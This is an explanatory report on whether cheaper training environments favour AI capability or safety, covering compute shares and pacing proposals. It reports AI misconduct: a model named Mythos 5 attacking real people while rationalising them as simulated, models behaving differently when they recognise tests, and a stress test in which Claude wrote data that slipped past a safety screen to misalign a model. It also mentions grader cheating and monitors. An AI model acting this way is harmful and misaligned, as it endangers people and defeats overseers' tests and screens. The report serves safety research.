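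In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Mythos 5 targeted real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking these people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar problems in models from other developers.

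If a developer rewarded good reasoning alone, training could teach a model to write better excuses. The judge also needs evidence from a source other than the model. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding conversation, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A judge that sees the evidence before the model's explanation may therefore be harder to mislead. In environments with a real database, a program can also check what the model changed.

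A judge may have poor standards. When Kutasov and colleagues chose their honeypot transcripts with the preference model Anthropic used in training, they got even worse results than with an ordinary language-model judge. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of how an agent should behave in such situations. A better standard helped. Rewriting answers to follow the constitution produced most of the benefit of the advice data.

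### Models increasingly recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model may consider whether it's being tested without acting differently. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure, based on readings of the model's internal activity. By that measure, awareness of a test shaped a meaningful choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card doesn't estimate whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

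Believing that a situation is fake can make a model behave better or worse. In OpenAI and Apollo's experiment, awareness of a test reduced covert actions. In Anthropic's simulations of the PyPI incident, models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that something was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

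It is hard to credit training for better behaviour when models may recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests. Training on generated scenarios could make the problem worse if the scenarios share obvious signs, since a model could get full marks by behaving well only when it sees those signs.

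More realistic scenarios can make models less likely to say they are being tested. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and triggers a rewrite if the message looks implausible. Researchers also rewrote the seed instructions by hand, adding more specific names, places and background. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2%, and the new instructions alone by 21.7%. Petri 3.0 adds an option to use the tested model's real operating instructions and surrounding software.

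Some clues that a scenario is a test are impossible to remove, because a scenario that tests whether a model abuses power has to give it unusual power. Anthropic therefore also asks Claude in its constitution to behave as if the consequences may be real, even when it suspects a test. If Claude did this reliably, recognising a test would matter much less. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation. This is sensible, given how readily Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet was a simulation.

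Such problems may be getting harder to detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are declining, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Harmful training data can pass screening

Developers normally screen generated data before training on it, but data can look harmless and still have a harmful effect. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), a stress test in which Claude tried to write data that would pass a safety screen and make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded given enough attempts.

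That experiment involved a deliberate effort to get past the screen, but a milder version of the problem can arise by accident, because screening data for good behaviour doesn't show what a model will learn from it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, two sets of honeypot transcripts passed the same kind of filter and showed the same good conduct, yet training on one left misconduct at 15%, while training on the other reduced it to 3%.

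Developers therefore also need to examine the model trained on the data. They can train a small model on each new batch and compare its behaviour with that of an identical model trained without the batch, using scenarios that weren't used to generate the data. This would catch many harmful batches, but only if the scenarios reveal the harm. A batch that looks safe on its own may also have a different effect when it is mixed with other data or used to train a larger model, so developers need to test the finished model as well.

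## Does cheaper construction help capability more than safety?

Cheaper construction by itself favours neither capability nor safety. Suppose a developer spends $90 million a year on environments that teach skills and $10 million on environments that teach safe conduct. If each environment costs $1,000, the developer gets 90,000 skill environments and 10,000 safety environments. If the cost falls to $100 and the budgets stay the same, it gets 900,000 and 100,000, so safety environments still make up a tenth of the total.

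Capability and safety training also share a stage, reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn in this stage to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless. Cheaper construction shifts the balance between capability and safety only if costs fall by different amounts for each, developers change how they divide their budgets, or one needs more computing than the other.

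### Graders favour capability

A coding environment needs little human attention once its tests work, but a safety scenario often needs someone to decide what good conduct would have been. Suppose human judgement makes up a tenth of the cost of a skill environment and two-fifths of the cost of a safety environment, and models do everything else for almost nothing. The $90 million then buys 900,000 skill environments, while the $10 million buys only 25,000 safety environments. Safety's share of all environments falls from 10% to under 3%.

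The online essay *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* makes a similar argument about AI research in general. It forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast took about a week to produce, and the essay warns that its model is highly uncertain.

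Safety work can progress just as fast when it has a clear score. The Next Web describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 in computing, they had recovered 97% of the performance gap that defined the task, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

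Safety training is at a disadvantage because much of the conduct it concerns is hard to score, not because it is about safety. A program can check whether an agent deleted a colleague's file or used a password it wasn't given, but it can't easily check whether an agent deliberately left a fact out of a report.

### Demand favours capability

The few developers that buy most environments sell products whose value depends on what their models can do. A better coding model brings in revenue directly, while safer conduct mostly prevents losses that may never happen. If environments become cheaper, developers have a stronger commercial reason to expand training on coding and office tasks than training on honesty. We don't know how large this effect is, because published prices and contracts don't list safety environments separately.

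Some commercial pressure favors safety. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits chose it for a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and says those employers then take more interest in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, but businesses would plausibly also pay for agents that don't cheat or delete files.

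### Computing costs favour safety

For long coding tasks, cheaper construction makes little difference. Mechanize estimates that each task takes $2,400 in computing, so cutting the price of building one from $200 to $20 lets the same total budget cover only 1.07 times as many tasks.

A short safety conversation is much cheaper to train on. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens instead of 500,000, and the other assumptions stay the same, computing costs $48 per scenario. Cutting the scenario's price from $200 to $20 then lowers the total from $248 to $68, so the same budget covers 3.6 times as many scenarios.

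This advantage disappears if the scenarios have to be as long as real work. Some misconduct appears only after an agent has spent hours on a task and run into an obstacle, and a ten-turn conversation can't reproduce that. Adding tools to safety training has also helped, so safety training will probably need more computing power.

Rough material can be more useful to safety teams than to capability teams, though. Thousands of mediocre examples of an agent planting a back door in a program are still useful for testing a monitor meant to catch it.

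### Dangerous situations are rare in real data

GitHub holds millions of past code changes that builders can turn into coding tasks. There is no comparable collection of serious misconduct by AI agents, so safety training can benefit more than capability training from invented situations.

Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how rare such cases are. In August 2026, its real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is more than 20,000 blocked decisions in a month, enough for a fair-sized dataset. But the rate of blocked decisions isn't the rate of dangerous behaviour, as 杨 points out in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only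 the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people. A developer that waited for real cases would collect the most serious ones slowly, and each would be an incident it had wanted to prevent.

Generation also suits safety because a model can turn one written principle into thousands of scenarios. A rule that an agent should report its own mistakes applies to bookkeeping, medicine, software and any other job a model can describe. Anthropic's training on advice about ethical dilemmas worked this way and needed little text. But an error in the principle will affect every scenario derived from it. Models also tend to repeat themselves, so 10,000 scenarios may contain far fewer distinct situations.

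### Work that helps both

Better graders make models more capable and better behaved, since a model that never learns to cheat is less likely to develop wider misconduct. A developer that spends part of its savings from cheaper construction on checking its graders therefore improves safety with money meant for capability. If it spends all the savings on more tasks, its models may cheat more.

Safety work can also be reused to advance capability. To test an agent's honesty, a safety team might build a program that generates a convincing fictional company, with email, files and colleagues. With a different grader, the same program could supply ordinary office tasks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a developer divides its computing. In the model, committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how well safety research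 will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

### Why an unchanged mix may not be enough

Even if the same share of environments were devoted to safety, a more capable model could do more harm. Suppose training cuts serious misconduct from one task in 10,000 to one in 100,000, but people give the model 20 times as many tasks because of its new skills. The number of incidents doubles, and each may be worse because the model can do more.

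Amodei (2026) gives this kind of reason for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that investment in preventing risks is no longer enough and that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up. The sequel adds that AI systems are also likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Both claims can be true, but AI systems will help with defense only if developers apply them to it soon enough.

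### Anthropic's computing in one week of July

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. The share was about 12% in the part of that work that AI drove.

Together, the two figures imply that AI-driven work used at most half of the research computing, since 12% of more than half would exceed 6% of the total. They also imply that less than 6% of the remaining computing went to safety. For example, if AI-driven work used a quarter of the total, 4% of the rest went to safety.

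At Anthropic, safety made up a larger share of the automated work than of the rest. This is some evidence against the view that automation displaces safety work, though it covers only one company for one week. The remaining computing presumably includes large training runs, which would lower safety's share there for reasons unrelated to automation.

The 6% figure also understates Anthropic's safety work. IT之家 reports that the figure leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, along with the computing that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which check for misuse. The company cautions that safety research often needs much less computing than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure all of its safety work. At the costs estimated earlier, if a developer spent 6% of its computing on $48 safety scenarios and 94% on $2,400 coding tasks, it would train on about three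 times as many scenarios as tasks.

Anthropic expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, and it plans to let independent evaluators inside the company check them. Several proposals would more directly change the balance between capability and safety.

### Sharing safety environments

Developers could share scenarios that test or train safe behavior instead of each building their own. This fits what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which companies publish safety methods and others adopt them. Anthropic has already tried a version of this by releasing Bloom and Petri. Other developers can now run the same kinds of test, but that doesn't show how much safer their models have become.

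Published scenarios may lose their value quickly, as public coding benchmarks have, because a model that recognises a scenario may behave well in it but not elsewhere. Developers could reduce this problem by sharing scenario generators and descriptions of the behaviour, then producing new scenarios privately. But a good generator is also the easiest part to reuse for capability training. A company that gets free safety tools can also spend the savings on making its models more capable.

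Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the wider strategy of leading by example. Anthropic wants to stay near the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages them to race on capability. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. He also says that a company can influence others without leading, though less strongly, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race. The objection is weaker against sharing itself, because a company in second place can also publish a scenario generator.

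### Reserving a share for safety

A developer could set aside some of its compute, money or expert time for safety environments. Anthropic has discussed reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

Computing is the easiest of these to check from outside. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that rely partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. As Kaplan points out, that measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would not restrict training environments.

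In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of their computing and move much of that computing from capabilities research to customers and safety. The table shows their hypothetical example of such a change.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Research with little effect on capability, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
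| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safety and similar work would rise from about 6% to 37% of research computing. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities computing from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

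The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary too fuzzy to measure perfectly, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as safety. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capability as capabilities research, and they list data generation as a central example. A better coding grader would therefore fall under a cap on capabilities research even though it reduces cheating, so a strict rule could discourage some of the most useful safety work.

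A loose rule would invite companies to relabel their projects. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects that companies classify as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size is still large, because Anthropic's whole safety share was about 6% of its research computing.

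Reserving a share of scenario generation for safety would probably achieve little on its own, because generating a scenario takes far fewer resources than training on it or checking it. Training runs and expert reviewers are scarcer, so reserving those would probably help more.

The source of the extra computing also matters. In Gan's model, a developer can take it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety work more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under one assumption about the initial risk, and from 25% to 14% under another. These results depend on the assumed returns to safety research, which nobody has measured well, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting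 risk.

### Making capabilities research wait for new models

A developer could also let safety teams use each new model before capabilities teams do. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends this kind of preferential access. Safety teams could use the new model to write safety scenarios and attack existing graders while the builders of ordinary coding tasks kept using the previous model.

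Amodei announced a small trial on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. The trial has no results yet. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

If a developer finished a new leading model every three months, a 14-day wait before capabilities teams could use each one would leave them a model behind 15% of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so almost all the time.

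Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far each rule would delay two milestones if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

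These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland welcomes the trial, partly as practice, but wants a longer wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. Häggström calculates that the waits would add only 84 days even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a loss of control. That assumes no progress during each wait, but capabilities teams could prepare experiments with the older model and run them as soon as the wait ended.

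Others worry that a longer wait would help rivals. Anthropic warned in June that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. In response to this concern about China, Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing, so it has room to slow down. That national advantage doesn't help an American company that waits while another doesn't, which is a reason to apply the rule to all of them.

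elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps on capabilities computing to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more lasting effects.

A waiting period is also hard to apply to work that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic's commitment depends on the research's aim, and a team that uses a new model to close loopholes in coding graders could honestly describe its aim as safety, even though the repaired graders would also help train a stronger successor. If Anthropic delayed such repairs, it would leave the loopholes open for another two weeks despite having a better tool for finding them.
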